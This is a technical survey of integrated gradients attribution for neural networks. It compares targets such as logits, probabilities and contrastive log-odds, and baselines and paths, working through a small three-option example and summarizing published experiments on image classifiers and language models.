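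Lerma and Lucas argue that integrated gradients has to use probabilities, because two networks that behave identically should get identical attributions. That conclusion depends on what counts as behavior. If the logits are the real output and the probabilities are just a convenient way to display them, the original and altered networks do behave differently. Lerma and Lucas reply that training compares only the probabilities with the correct answers, since even software that takes logits as input applies a softmax internally. This seems right for a network that chooses among options, because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the softmax's output or anything computed from it.

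Heatmaps made from logit gradients often look sensible, even though those gradients can be arbitrary. Srinivas and Fleuret explain this by reading a logit as an unnormalized log-density, the network's measure of how typical the input is of a class. Adding the same function of the input to every logit changes the input's overall typicality but not the comparison between classes. When they trained a network so that this implicit density matched the real images more closely, its gradients became more structured and explained its behavior better. The extra training objective reduced accuracy on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs, from 78.0% to 72.2%.

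On this reading, a logit attribution shows what makes the picture look like a dog, but not why the network classified it as a dog rather than a wolf. Features common to dogs and wolves can dominate the map.

### The case for logits, and how to repair them

Hentschel (2026), in *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, argues for the logit scale. He reasons that logits are the quantities a classifier adds up, while the softmax is a fixed formula that contributes nothing the network has learned and "saturates and couples the classes".

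The three-option network shows the benefit of additivity. Its logits are linear, so their slopes are the same at every point. For the logits, but not for A's probability, one gradient gives the exact attribution, and switching on one feature at a time gives the same answer as moving both together.

Adding a fourth option, D, whose logit always equals B's, shows the coupling. A's probability at the input falls to 0.560, and $x_1$'s attribution for it falls from 0.135 to 0.077, while $x_2$'s attribution barely changes, from 0.237 to 0.233. A's logit and the log-odds of A over B do not change. This sensitivity to D is appropriate when explaining what made A likely, because D competes with A, but not when explaining why A beat B.

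The logits of trained image classifiers also level off, as they did in the Split IG experiments, so saturation is a weaker reason to attribute the logit instead of the probability.

Hentschel notes that logits are defined only up to a constant, and he subtracts the mean logit from each before attribution. He also proposes a baseline with a neutral prediction. Centering the logits removes any function they all share. In the example, A's centered attributions are 0.67 for each feature, both before and after we subtract $2x_1$ from every logit. Centering also keeps everything that affects the choice, since the centered logits and the probabilities determine each other.

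Taking the difference of two logits also works, because the shared function cancels. The difference is the log-odds between the two options, and its attributions are the differences between the two logits' attributions. For A over B, that is $(2, 1)$ minus $(2, 0)$, or $(0, 1)$. The log-odds don't depend on the other options, so an analyst can restrict a language model to two possible answers and get the same attributions as with the full vocabulary. A temperature multiplies all the attributions by the same constant, so the ranking of the features doesn't change.

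The centered logit depends on which options are listed and weights them equally, however plausible they are. It is the average of A's log-odds against every option, with A itself counted as zero, so an option with almost no probability counts as much as the closest rival. If the network had 998 options like C instead of one, the mean logit would barely change with the inputs, and A's centered attributions would be 1.996 and 0.999, practically the same as for the raw logit. Centering fully resolves the objection about shifts, but with a thousand options it may do very little to explain why the winner beat the runner-up.

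### Contrasts in language models

A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and a good next token has to satisfy many requirements. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, argue that an ordinary attribution mixes the evidence for all of them. Their example is the prompt "Can you stop the dog from", which GPT-2 continues with "barking". Ordinary attributions give most of the credit to the last word, "from". That word rules out verbs without "-ing", but it doesn't rule out "crying" or "walking".

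Yin and Neubig therefore explain why the model predicted one token rather than a foil, another token it could have produced. For example, the word "dog" in the input favors "barking" over "crying", while "stop" favors "barking" over "walking", because people more often want to stop something annoying.

They built contrastive versions of three simple methods: measuring the size of the gradient, multiplying the gradient by the input, and erasing each word in turn. Each version uses the model's output for the predicted token minus its output for the foil, instead of the output for the predicted token alone. They didn't test integrated gradients, but the same change of target applies directly to it.

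Yin and Neubig's first experiment used BLiMP, a collection of English sentence pairs that differ minimally and in which only one sentence is grammatical. For instance, replacing the last word of "Many teenagers were helping themselves" with "herself" breaks the agreement with "teenagers". For five grammatical phenomena, they wrote rules to find the word that determines the correct choice in each pair, then checked whether the attributions pointed to it. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-Neo (2.7 billion).

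Contrastive attributions generally matched the deciding words better than ordinary ones in both models, and the ordinary ones did not always do better than random numbers. For most of the methods, the advantage of contrastive attributions was larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction, which fits the idea that ordinary attributions put too much weight on nearby words. But the test assumes that the model uses the word a grammarian would use, so a method could score worse for correctly showing that the model relied on something else.

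In the second experiment, ten graduate students in machine learning saw a prompt and two possible next words and guessed which one GPT-2 had given the higher probability. They gave 4,000 answers, about 800 for each condition. The model was right in exactly half of the cases, so always guessing the sensible word would have done no better than chance.

| Explanation shown | Correct guesses | Correct when the model was wrong | Explanations rated useful |
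|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
| Gradient times input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Gradient times input, contrastive | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Erasure | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Erasure, contrastive | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Yin and Neubig report that the contrastive versions improved accuracy significantly, after adjusting for differences between students and word pairs. But the improvements are about 1.5 points, or 12 to 13 answers out of 800. A simple comparison of two groups of that size has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so this is weak evidence that contrasts help people predict a model's output. The rise in perceived usefulness for erasure, from 46.5% to 64.9%, is much harder to explain by chance.

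A contrastive explanation can change with the foil. To see how much the foil matters, Yin and Neubig compared each of a set of common words with 10,000 foils across 500 sentences and grouped the foils by the attributions they produced. Many foils were interchangeable. When the predicted word was "he", for example, "she", "her" and "herself" fell into one group, and when it was a singular noun, there was a group of plural foils. An analyst who wants to know how the model chooses gender or grammatical number can therefore pick one foil of the right kind and probably needn't try the rest.

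### Contrasts in image classifiers

For image classifiers, Wang and Wang proposed in 2022 to subtract all the rivals at once, each weighted by its probability among the rivals. By the softmax formula above, this weighted contrast is the gradient of the option's log-odds against the rest, so it points in the same direction as the gradient of the probability. An analyst can therefore get this direction by computing the gradient from the probability instead of the logit. Along a path, however, the two gradients still weight the steps differently, as we saw.

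Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiments with their own code. The most informative one used a classifier trained on 200 bird species and only images on which the runner-up species had a probability above 0.1. For each image they kept the regions that counted for a species, or those that counted against it, and blurred the rest. They then measured how the top two species divided their combined probability. These are the results with Grad-CAM:

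| Regions kept | Share measured | Original image | Map from the logit | Map from the probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the top species | Top species | 0.712 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| Against the top species | Top species | 0.712 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| For the runner-up | Runner-up | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Against the runner-up | Runner-up | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The difference between attributing the logit and attributing the probability is clearest for the regions marked as counting against the runner-up. Keeping only those regions should lower the runner-up's share. It fell from 0.288 to 0.199 with the probability as the target, but rose to 0.402 with the logit. The number of altered pixels was the same for both targets, so the size of the blurred area doesn't explain the difference. Filling the other regions with zeros or the average color instead of blurring them gave a similar pattern,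 as did two other attribution methods.

In another experiment on nine networks, Eriksson and colleagues nudged the pixels of images in the direction each explanation indicated. Nudges based on the logit, or on the logit minus the mean of its rivals, raised the logit. Nudges based on the weighted contrast, or on the gap to the strongest rival alone, raised the probability and the accuracy.

The reproduction supported the main claims, but its heatmaps had much larger negative areas than the published ones. One equation in the original paper was also wrong, and the original experiments used nudges three times as large as the paper reported.

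The reproduction also gives some evidence that shifts are a minor problem in ordinary networks. Subtracting the mean of the rivals gave almost the same heatmaps as the raw logit, which suggests that the logits had little in common to remove. The way these networks are trained may explain this. Under the standard loss, the slopes of the loss with respect to the logits always sum to zero, so plain gradient descent never changes the sum of the final layer's weights across classes. Any shift that layer adds to all the logits therefore comes mostly from the random starting weights, and it largely averages out over hundreds of classes.

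If that is right, arbitrary shifts are mainly a danger when someone has tampered with a network. In ordinary use, the problem with a raw logit is that it leaves out the one or two other options the network could realistically have chosen. Averaging over all the other options doesn't single those out.

A test of the two targets by Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) supports the same conclusion, although its scoring method favors probabilities. Their paper, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, proposes a variant of integrated gradients whose path brings in an image's broad structure before its details. They normally attribute the probability, but as a check they also ran the variant with the raw logit on three image datasets and three networks.

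Attributing the logit did worse in all nine settings. The score is the area under the network's confidence curve as pixels are added in order of attribution, minus the area as they are removed. Using the logit lowered the score by 0.129 on average, from about 0.4, a drop of roughly a third.

Kim and colleagues explain this result by saturated logits, whose gradients become tiny or unstable. That explanation is doubtful because the softmax also saturates. More likely, the score tracks confidence, which doesn't respond to pixels that help all the likely classes equally. Logit attributions rank such pixels higher than probability attributions do. The test also leaves out plain integrated gradients and the log-odds between two classes, so it is evidence against using raw logits but not against using differences between them. Experiments that plant a backdoor or a shortcut in a network can compare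 the targets more fairly, because the researchers know the true cause in advance.

### Explaining the whole distribution at once

Sometimes the goal is to explain how each feature moved all the probabilities, rather than just one option's. The usual approach explains each option separately against the rest. Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions*, object that these separate explanations don't combine into one coherent explanation.

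In the three-option network, for example, we can start from each option's baseline log-odds against the other two and add only $x_1$'s attribution. Converting the results to probabilities gives 0.468 for A, 0.435 for B and 0.063 for C. These add up to 0.966, so the network could never output them. Attributing the probabilities directly would keep the sum at one, but in other networks an intermediate value could fall below zero.

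Noé and colleagues combine distributions by multiplying them option by option and rescaling the result to sum to one, which takes the place of ordinary addition. Each feature's contribution is also a distribution, which they call a Shapley composition. It shows which options the feature favored, and is uniform if the feature changed nothing. Combining the average prediction with all the features' compositions gives the actual prediction, which is the counterpart of completeness. They prove that this is the only way to divide the prediction that satisfies this form of completeness, treats interchangeable features equally and respects linear combinations of models.

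In the main example, a classifier assigns an iris flower to one of three species from four measurements. For one versicolor flower, petal width and petal length changed the distribution most, by 1.27 and 1.02, compared with 0.36 and 0.28 for sepal width and sepal length. Petal length had almost no effect on the standing of virginica, so its main effect was to favor versicolor over setosa. A separate list of attributions for each species would make this harder to see.

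The method uses Shapley values, and the computation it requires grows quickly with the number of features. Noé and colleagues' procedure for estimating the compositions also assumes that the features are independent, and they tested it only on small illustrative examples.

Integrated gradients can give the same kind of explanation if we attribute every centered logit and exponentiate the attributions. In the three-option network, $x_1$ multiplies the odds of A over C and of B over C by 7.39, which changes the probabilities of A, B and C from equal to 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. Feature $x_2$ then multiplies the odds of A over B and over C by 2.72, which gives the final probabilities of 0.705, 0.260 and 0.035. Since the logits are linear here, Shapley values with the same baseline would be identical.

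On the scale that Noé and colleagues use for distance, $x_1$ moved the distribution by 1.63 and $x_2$ by 0.82. Thus $x_1$ changed the distribution most, even though it did nothing to separate the top two options. An analyst who has the attributions of all the centered logits can compare any two options by subtracting their attributions. Computing them all requires a backward pass for every option at every step, which takes little compute for three options but is impractical for a full vocabulary.

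### Choosing a target

For a network that picks the highest-scoring option, the best default output to attribute is the log-odds of the chosen option over the runner-up. The network's choice changes exactly when the chosen option's log-odds over some rival fall below zero, and its log-odds over the runner-up are the closest to zero. If the person asking has another option in mind, such as the diagnosis a doctor expected, that option should replace the runner-up. When several rivals score close to the chosen option, its log-odds against all of them together summarize the choice better than a comparison with any one of them.

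The probability is the right target when its value matters in itself, as with a risk score, a predicted market share or an option that the network draws at random. For tokens that start out very unlikely, the log-probability gives a more balanced account of what made them plausible choices. Centered logits for every option are worth the extra computation when the list of options is short and the whole distribution matters.

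A raw logit is a safe target when the network has only one logit, as many yes-or-no classifiers do, because that logit is already the log-odds of yes over no. With several options, the analyst should subtract another option's logit from it. The analyst should choose the target and any foil before looking at the attributions, and report them with the attributions, because changing only the target changed $x_1$ from the more important feature to an irrelevant one.

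## Choosing the baseline

The baseline is the "that" in the question "why this rather than that?" So far, the baseline for the three-option network has been $(0, 0)$. If the path starts at $(1, 0)$ instead, A's probability rises from 0.468 to 0.705. Feature $x_1$ equals 1 at both ends of the path, so its attribution is zero, and $x_2$ is credited with the whole rise of 0.237.

At $(0, 0)$ the three options are equally likely, so the attributions explain why A became more likely than the other two. At $(1, 0)$ A and B are equally likely and C has a probability near zero, so the attributions explain why A became more likely than B. The next table adds three more baselines. The target is always A's probability at $(1, 1)$.

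| Baseline | Probabilities of A, B and C there | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0)$ | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 0.135 | 0.237 | 0.372 |
| $(1, 0)$ | 0.468, 0.468, 0.063 | 0 | 0.237 | 0.237 |
| $(0, 1)$ | 0.576, 0.212, 0.212 | 0.129 | 0 | 0.129 |
| $(-3, 0)$ | 0.002, 0.002, 0.995 | 0.573 | 0.130 | 0.703 |
| $(1, -6)$ | 0.002, 0.879, 0.119 | 0 | 0.703 | 0.703 |

(That $x_2$ gets 0.237 in both of the first two rows is a coincidence.)

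A contrastive target removes some of this variation. The log-odds of A over B equal $x_2$, so when they are the target, $x_1$ gets zero attribution with every baseline in the table.

### Zero and black inputs

Sundararajan and colleagues suggest a black image as the baseline for image networks and a vector of zeros for text. They advise developers to check that the network's score at the baseline is near zero, but add that a good baseline needs more than this. A near-zero score means the attributions add up to almost the whole output, so a reader can treat them as shares of the output and ignore the baseline.

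A classifier with a thousand classes can pass this check easily, because an even spread gives each class a probability of 0.001. With only three options, a baseline that gives A a near-zero probability must give B and C nearly all the probability between them. The last two baselines in the table both pass, but $x_1$ gets more than four fifths of the rise from $(-3, 0)$ and none of it from $(1, -6)$. The network is almost certain of C at the first baseline and strongly favors B at the second, so the first set of attributions explains the choice of A over C and the second explains the choice of A over B. No single baseline can give all three options a near-zero probability, which matters if an analyst wants to compare attributions across options.

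The advice suits log-odds much better. A log-odds of zero means the two options are equally likely, so a baseline with a near-zero score favors neither.

A zero input is easy to state, easy to reproduce and the same for every case. Cui and Fan (2026) defend it on principle in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*. They argue that people and networks both read an image from its pixel values, which count up from zero, and that it is almost impossible to work backwards from a desired output to an input. They would therefore fix the baseline at the all-zero image and accept whatever scores the network gives it. Those scores are not zero. An object detector, for example, still outputs boxes and class scores for a black image.

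The most serious drawback is that the formula gives zero attribution to any feature that has the same value in the baseline and the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a medical model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's reading is 0, which would be fatal, a baseline of zeros gives blood sugar an attribution of zero. For the same reason, a black baseline can't highlight the black parts of a killer whale, and a baseline of another color can't highlight parts of an image that match that color. A baseline is meant to give missing features zero attribution, so this is a problem only when the value that stands for "missing" also carries information.

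### Distant, blurred and random inputs

The same article examines four image baselines that might avoid the blind spot. The maximum-distance baseline sets every pixel to the allowed value furthest from its actual one, so every pixel changes along the path. But the resulting image still shows the object's outlines, like a photographic negative, so it is a poor model of missing information.

A blurred copy of the image is closer to what people mean by missing detail. But it differs from the original mostly at edges and fine texture, so smooth areas tend to get small attributions even where the network relies on them.

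A baseline of random noise favors no color or region. One version draws each pixel uniformly from the allowed range, and another adds Gaussian noise to the actual image. In a single draw, some pixels will land close to their actual values by chance and get almost no attribution. Averaging the attributions over many draws removes these scattered blind spots. With the Gaussian version, the analyst must also choose how much noise to add. A little noise leaves the baseline almost identical to the input, which brings back the problems of the local slope.

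To compare these baselines, the article removed the pixels with the highest attributions from 1,000 correctly classified photographs, replacing those pixels with either an average value or blurred pixels. Uniform noise and baselines drawn from the training images did better than most. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test itself removed pixels by blurring them. A removal test has to replace the removed pixels with something, so it has its own baseline and probably favors attributions that use the same one. The article doesn't conclude that any one baseline is best.

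### The input of maximum entropy

An input that looks empty to a person may not be empty to a network. A classifier that separates black images from white ones, for instance, would find a black image highly informative. Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, uses this example to argue that the network should determine the baseline. He measures the network's uncertainty by the entropy of its choice probabilities,

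$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$$

which is zero when one option has all the probability and largest when all the options are equally likely. The baseline is the input with the highest entropy. Tan finds it by gradient ascent, repeatedly adjusting the pixels in the direction that raises $H$. He needs only one search per network, because the result doesn't depend on the image to be explained. The search also weakens Cui and Fan's claim that nobody can work backwards from an output to an input, at least for classifiers.

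Zeros were a good baseline for the three-option network because $(0, 0)$ is its only input of maximum entropy, but they aren't always. Tan trained small networks on artificial tables in which he knew which columns mattered, and tried every constant baseline in the valid range. The attributions were most accurate near the baseline with the highest entropy, which was often some distance from zero.

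On image networks he scored eleven baselines by replacing the pixels with positive attributions and measuring how much information the network lost, judged by the entropy of its prediction. These are the average scores for some of them, where higher is better:

| Baseline | Digits, fully connected network | Digits, convolutional network | CIFAR10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
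| Maximum distance | 0.131 | 0.382 | 0.379 |
| Blurred | 0.274 | 0.517 | 0.379 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| Maximum entropy, one value for all pixels | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| Maximum entropy, pixels free to differ | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |
| Random map, for comparison | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |

The maximum-entropy baselines did well, but the test favours them because it replaces pixels with those of the maximum-entropy image. Even so, Gaussian noise did slightly better on ResNet18, the most realistic of the three networks. The maximum-distance baseline did badly on both digit networks, which fits the objection that it retains too much of the original image.

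In a large network, many inputs may come close to maximum entropy, some of them meaningless patterns, and the attributions will depend on which one the search finds. Equal probabilities also don't always represent a lack of information. If 95% of payments are legitimate, a fraud detector with no information about a payment should give "legitimate" a probability of 0.95, not 0.5.

### Averages over real inputs and contrasting cases

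Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, replaces the single baseline with a distribution $D$, usually the training data:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')\big]$$

Here $\mathrm{IG}_i(x, x')$ is the ordinary attribution of feature $i$ when the path starts at $x'$. In practice, software uses sampling to avoid computing a full path for every baseline. For each sample, it draws a random training input $x'$ and a random point on the path from $x'$ to $x$, computes the gradient there, and multiplies each feature's component by $x_i - x'_i$. It then averages the results over many samples.

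Suppose the data for the three-option network consist of four equally common inputs, $(0, 0)$, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$. The table at the start of this section gives the ordinary attributions with each of the first three as the baseline, and a path from $(1, 1)$ to itself gives zero for both features. Averaging over the four baselines gives 0.066 for $x_1$ and 0.118 for $x_2$. Their sum, 0.185 when computed from the unrounded values, is A's probability at the input minus its average over the data. The averaged attributions therefore explain why A is more likely at this input than at one drawn at random from the data.

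The main advantages of this method are that every baseline is realistic and no input value always gets zero attribution. It needs more samples than a single baseline does before the attributions sum to the correct total, because it averages over baselines as well as positions along the path. It also combines many comparisons into one, including some with baselines for which the network makes the same choice, and these do little to explain why it didn't choose something else.

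An analyst who wants to compare the choice with a particular alternative can instead use a real case that received that alternative as the baseline. Hentschel notes that the natural reference for explaining why the lender rejected an application is the set of accepted ones. Merrick and Taly made the same kind of comparison with Shapley values. In the three-option network, B wins at $(1, -1)$, where A's probability is 0.245. With that point as the baseline, the whole 0.461 rise in A's probability is attributed to $x_2$.

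A baseline case for which the network chose the other option suits the log-odds between the two options, and the comparison is easy to understand. But a single case may differ from the input in many ways unrelated to the question. An accepted loan applicant might be older, live elsewhere and want a smaller loan than the rejected one, and a different accepted applicant could give different attributions. Averaging over a group of such cases makes the result less dependent on any one of them.

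### Canonical Integrated Gradients

Hentschel's own proposal, Canonical Integrated Gradients, starts from the prediction instead of the input. He takes the standard question to be why the network makes this prediction rather than a neutral one. He defines the neutral prediction as the best constant guess with no information about the case. For a classifier, this is each option's overall frequency, which he estimates by averaging the network's probabilities over the data. For the four inputs above, the averages are 0.521 for A, 0.318 for B and 0.161 for C.

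Usually many inputs produce the neutral prediction. With ten options, it fixes nine log-odds, so an image of 64 pixels still has 55 dimensions in which to vary. The three-option network is an exception, because it has two features and two log-odds to match, which leaves only the point $(0.341, 0.492)$. Where there are many neutral inputs, the method averages over the realistic ones:

$$\mathrm{CIG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{IG}_i(x, X') \;\big|\; \tilde z(X') = \tilde z^*\big]$$

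Here $X'$ is an input drawn from the data, $\tilde z(X')$ is its list of centered logits, and $\tilde z^*$ is the list for the neutral prediction. The attributions add up to the target's value at $x$ minus its neutral value.

Hardly any real input is exactly neutral, so the method gives each training input $x_j$ a weight that falls as its prediction moves away from neutral:

$$q_j \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\left\|\frac{\tilde z(x_j) - \tilde z^*}{\tau}\right\|^2\right)$$

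The setting $\tau$ determines how quickly the weights fall. Hentschel sets it to a low percentile of the observed distances from neutrality, such as the fifth. He then changes the weights as little as possible so that the weighted average of the centered logits is exactly $\tilde z^*$. The final attribution is the weighted average of the ordinary attributions from all these inputs.

He uses this definition to judge other baselines. Let $A_i$ be the attribution of feature $i$ averaged over some baseline distribution $D$, let $f$ be the target, and let $f_0$ be its neutral value. Completeness then gives

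$$\sum_i \big(A_i - \mathrm{CIG}_i\big) = f_0 - \mathbb{E}_D\big[f(X')\big]$$

The difference between the two totals therefore depends only on how far the average prediction at the baselines is from neutral. The average input usually doesn't give a neutral prediction, because a nonlinear network's output at the average input isn't its average output. Expected Gradients gives the correct total if the average prediction over the data is neutral, but it may divide that total differently among the features.

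Hentschel shows both errors in a regression with an exact solution, $f(x) = (x_1 - 1)^2 + x_2$, where both features follow a standard normal distribution. The neutral prediction is 2, but the average input $(0, 0)$ gives 1, so attributions from the average input explain the prediction's difference from 1 instead of 2. Expected Gradients explains the difference from 2, but on every input it gives $x_1$ 0.44 less than the canonical method does and $x_2$ 0.44 more. More data doesn't remove this discrepancy. Under Expected Gradients, attributions from individual baselines also had 3.83 times the variance.

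In the three-option network, the second error nearly disappears. With A's probability as the target, the average input $(0.5, 0.5)$ gives a total of 0.159, which is less than the neutral gap of 0.185. Expected Gradients gives attributions of 0.066 and 0.118, compared with 0.067 and 0.118 from the neutral point.

For a classifier, whether the Expected Gradients attributions add up to the right total also depends on the target. Choice probabilities average to the neutral prediction by definition, but centered logits may not average to their neutral values, because the softmax isn't linear. In this example, the attributions for A's centered logit sum to 0.667, while its gap from the neutral value is 0.778.

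"Bias" in these comparisons means distance from Hentschel's own definition. An analyst who wants to know how a case differs from a randomly drawn one can correctly use Expected Gradients.

He tested the method on 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. A small network trained on 1,257 of them classified 98.1% of the other 540 correctly. The target was the centered logit of the predicted digit. He compared four baselines: a black image, the average training image, Expected Gradients and the canonical method.

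Averaged over the test images, each pixel's importance was almost the same for every baseline except the black image. The correlation with the canonical method was 0.989 for Expected Gradients, 0.990 for the average image and 0.754 for the black image. Agreement was weaker on individual images, where Expected Gradients and the average image each shared about four of the five most important pixels with the canonical method, and the black image shared two or three. The most important pixel was the same in only 55% of images for Expected Gradients and 59% for the average image.

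The canonical method also took only about 2% of the computation that Expected Gradients needs with the whole training set, because Hentschel could match the neutral prediction by keeping just 23 training images as baselines. The canonical method's advantage in variance was small here, with a median ratio of 1.08.

That small ratio may reflect a difficulty with accurate classifiers, which rarely make neutral predictions. This network's average log loss on the test images was 0.062, which corresponds to a probability of about 94% for the correct digit, so very few images can have predictions close to neutral, or about 10% for each digit. The weighted baselines probably reach neutrality by averaging confident predictions for different digits, much as Expected Gradients does, rather than by using images that leave the network undecided. The four-input example has the same difficulty, since none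 of its inputs is close to $(0.341, 0.492)$.

The number of options is another limit. Distances from neutrality have one fewer dimension than there are options, and Hentschel notes that the estimate converges more slowly as options are added. A language model's full vocabulary probably has too many options for this estimate to be practical, although the log-odds between two tokens would need only one dimension.

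The digit experiment measures how far the baselines agree, so it can't show which one describes the network best. The proposal comes from a single-author working paper, dated July 2026, with three examples, none of them large. Its most useful contribution may be the definition of neutrality, which any analyst can use to check a baseline by running it through the network and comparing the probabilities with the overall frequencies of the options.

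### Baselines for text

In a language model, the path runs between embeddings, and no embedding obviously stands for a missing word. Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025), in *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, set out four candidates for a model based on RoBERTa that scores how strongly a text expresses the pursuit of goals:

| Baseline for each word | What it stands for in the model |
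|---|---|
| Vector of zeros | No token in particular |
| Padding embedding | Filler that brings short texts up to a fixed length, which models normally ignore |
| Mask embedding | A hidden token |
| Mean of all embeddings | A blend that matches no actual token |

They left the text's start and end markers unchanged in the baseline, so these markers get an attribution of zero. When a prompt contains fixed instructions and a list of answers, those tokens can also be kept the same, which limits the explanation to the part of the prompt that varies.

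The mask embedding seems the best candidate, but according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, it represents absence only if the model has learned to treat it that way. The paper presents Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model that learns by filling in masked tokens. During training, the share of masked tokens in a block varies at random from none to all, so the model has seen text ranging from complete to fully masked. An ordinary language model, which predicts each token from the ones before it, is not trained this way. Zeros and padding are unfamiliar inputs to it, so its output on them may reflect how it handles strange inputs rather than how it predicts without the word.

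By the same reasoning, adding a mask token to an ordinary model without further training would not help. RoBERTa is an intermediate case because its original training hid a minority of the tokens in each text but never all of them, and later training for a specific task often hides none.

The argument is convincing for the start of the path but weaker for the rest, because training includes masks and words but not the blends between them. It also comes from a company arguing for its own model, and a direct comparison of baselines on the same model would be stronger evidence.

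For an ordinary language model, a real contrasting text is often the safest baseline. To explain why GPT-2 gives "barking" a higher probability than "crying" after "Can you stop the dog from", an analyst could use the same prompt with "baby" in place of "dog" as the baseline, provided that both are single tokens. Because the prompts differ only at that position, completeness guarantees that it receives the entire change in log-odds. Running the model on both prompts and subtracting the log-odds gives the same answer without any gradients, so integrated gradients is useful only when the two texts differ in several places.

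### Reporting how much the baseline matters

Changing the baseline can change the question being asked, so attributions that change with it are not necessarily unreliable. A sensitivity check should compare baselines intended for the same question, such as black, blurred and random images that all represent "no picture". The analyst should choose these baselines, like the target, in advance.

For each baseline, the report should give the attributions, the network's probabilities for the main options at the baseline, and the total change in the target from baseline to input. The probabilities show whether a supposedly neutral baseline favors one option. The report should also state whether the largest attributions keep their signs and order across baselines.

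These comparisons should be made for individual cases, because averages hide disagreement. In Hentschel's third example, a network that predicts house prices, the average importance of the features under the canonical method and under Expected Gradients had a correlation of 0.996. But when the canonical method was compared with Expected Gradients and with the average input, the most important feature differed for roughly 17% to 20% of the houses.

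When baselines are drawn from a distribution, the report should also give the number of draws and the standard error of each attribution. Too few draws can distort a ranking of features by absolute attribution, because random error inflates a feature's average absolute attribution, especially if its true attribution is near zero.

If the top feature changes among baselines used to ask the same question, researchers should report the change and give the range of attributions. If the baselines are used to ask different questions, researchers should state which comparison each result is based on.

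## Choosing the path, and what the axioms justify

The target and the baseline determine the total change to divide among the features, and the path determines each feature's share. So far the path has been a straight line, along which both features of the three-option network rise from 0 to 1 together. An analyst could instead raise $x_1$ first and then $x_2$, raise $x_2$ first and then $x_1$, or follow a curve.

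### How the path changes the shares

Let $\gamma(\alpha)$ be any continuous path from the baseline at $\alpha = 0$ to the input at $\alpha = 1$, and let $\gamma_i(\alpha)$ be the value of feature $i$ at position $\alpha$. The attribution of feature $i$ along this path is

$$A_i^\gamma(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha$$

Sundararajan and colleagues call every method of this form a path method. The formula multiplies the slope for feature $i$ by the feature's speed, so a feature collects attribution only while it moves. On the straight line, the speed is always $x_i - x'_i$, and the formula becomes the one for integrated gradients. The proof of completeness relied only on the chain rule, so the attributions add up to the same total on every path. For A's probability, they are:

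| Path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ first, then $x_2$ | 0.135 | 0.237 | 0.372 |
| $x_2$ first, then $x_1$ | 0.129 | 0.243 | 0.372 |
| Average of the two orders | 0.132 | 0.240 | 0.372 |
| Straight line | 0.135 | 0.237 | 0.372 |

The order matters because the features interact. The slope of A's probability in $x_1$ is $2p_Ap_C$, and it changes with $x_2$ at the rate $2p_Ap_C(1 - 2p_A)$. Raising $x_2$ therefore increases the effect of $x_1$ when A's probability is below one half and reduces it when A's probability is above one half. The attributions on two paths differ by the integral of this rate over the region between the paths. For the straight line and the path that raises $x_1$ first, the positive and negative parts of the integral almost cancel, so those two rows differ only in the fourth decimal place.

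The path makes no difference when the inputs don't interact. The log-odds of A over B equal $x_2$, so every path attributes zero to $x_1$ and the whole change of 1 to $x_2$. In a deep network, the log-odds usually contain interactions too, so a contrastive target doesn't generally remove the dependence on the path.

### The straight line and the Shapley value

Averaging a feature's attribution over all orders of switching on the features gives its Shapley value, which Merrick and Taly used for loan applications. Here it is close to the straight-line result, but the two can differ sharply. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $\min(x_1, x_2)$, the smaller of two features, with the baseline at $(0, 0)$ and the input at $(1, 3)$.

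On the straight line, $x_2$ is always three times $x_1$ and the output equals $x_1$, so $x_1$ gets the entire change of 1. If the features move one at a time, the output stays at 0 until the later one moves, so that feature gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature one half.

Sundararajan and colleagues say the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective. At the input, only raising $x_1$ would increase the output, which favors the straight line. But neither feature could have raised the output on its own, which favors an equal split.

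The straight-line path can also give unstable attributions. If the input is $(2.99, 3)$, $x_1$ gets the whole 2.99, and if it is $(3.01, 3)$, $x_2$ gets the whole 3. The Shapley value gives each feature about 1.5 in both cases. At exactly $(3, 3)$, integrated gradients is undefined because the path runs along the kink, where neither slope exists. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) proves that ReLU and maximum functions can make attributions this sensitive to the input. If the target's slopes change gradually, a small change in the input can have only a limited effect on the attributions.

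Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2025), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, compare the two methods on a smooth function, $x_1^{100}x_2$. If both features rise from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to $2^{101}$. For a product of powers, integrated gradients divides this change in proportion to the exponents, so $x_1$ gets 100/101 of it. The Shapley value again gives each feature half, because the output stays at zero unless both features change.

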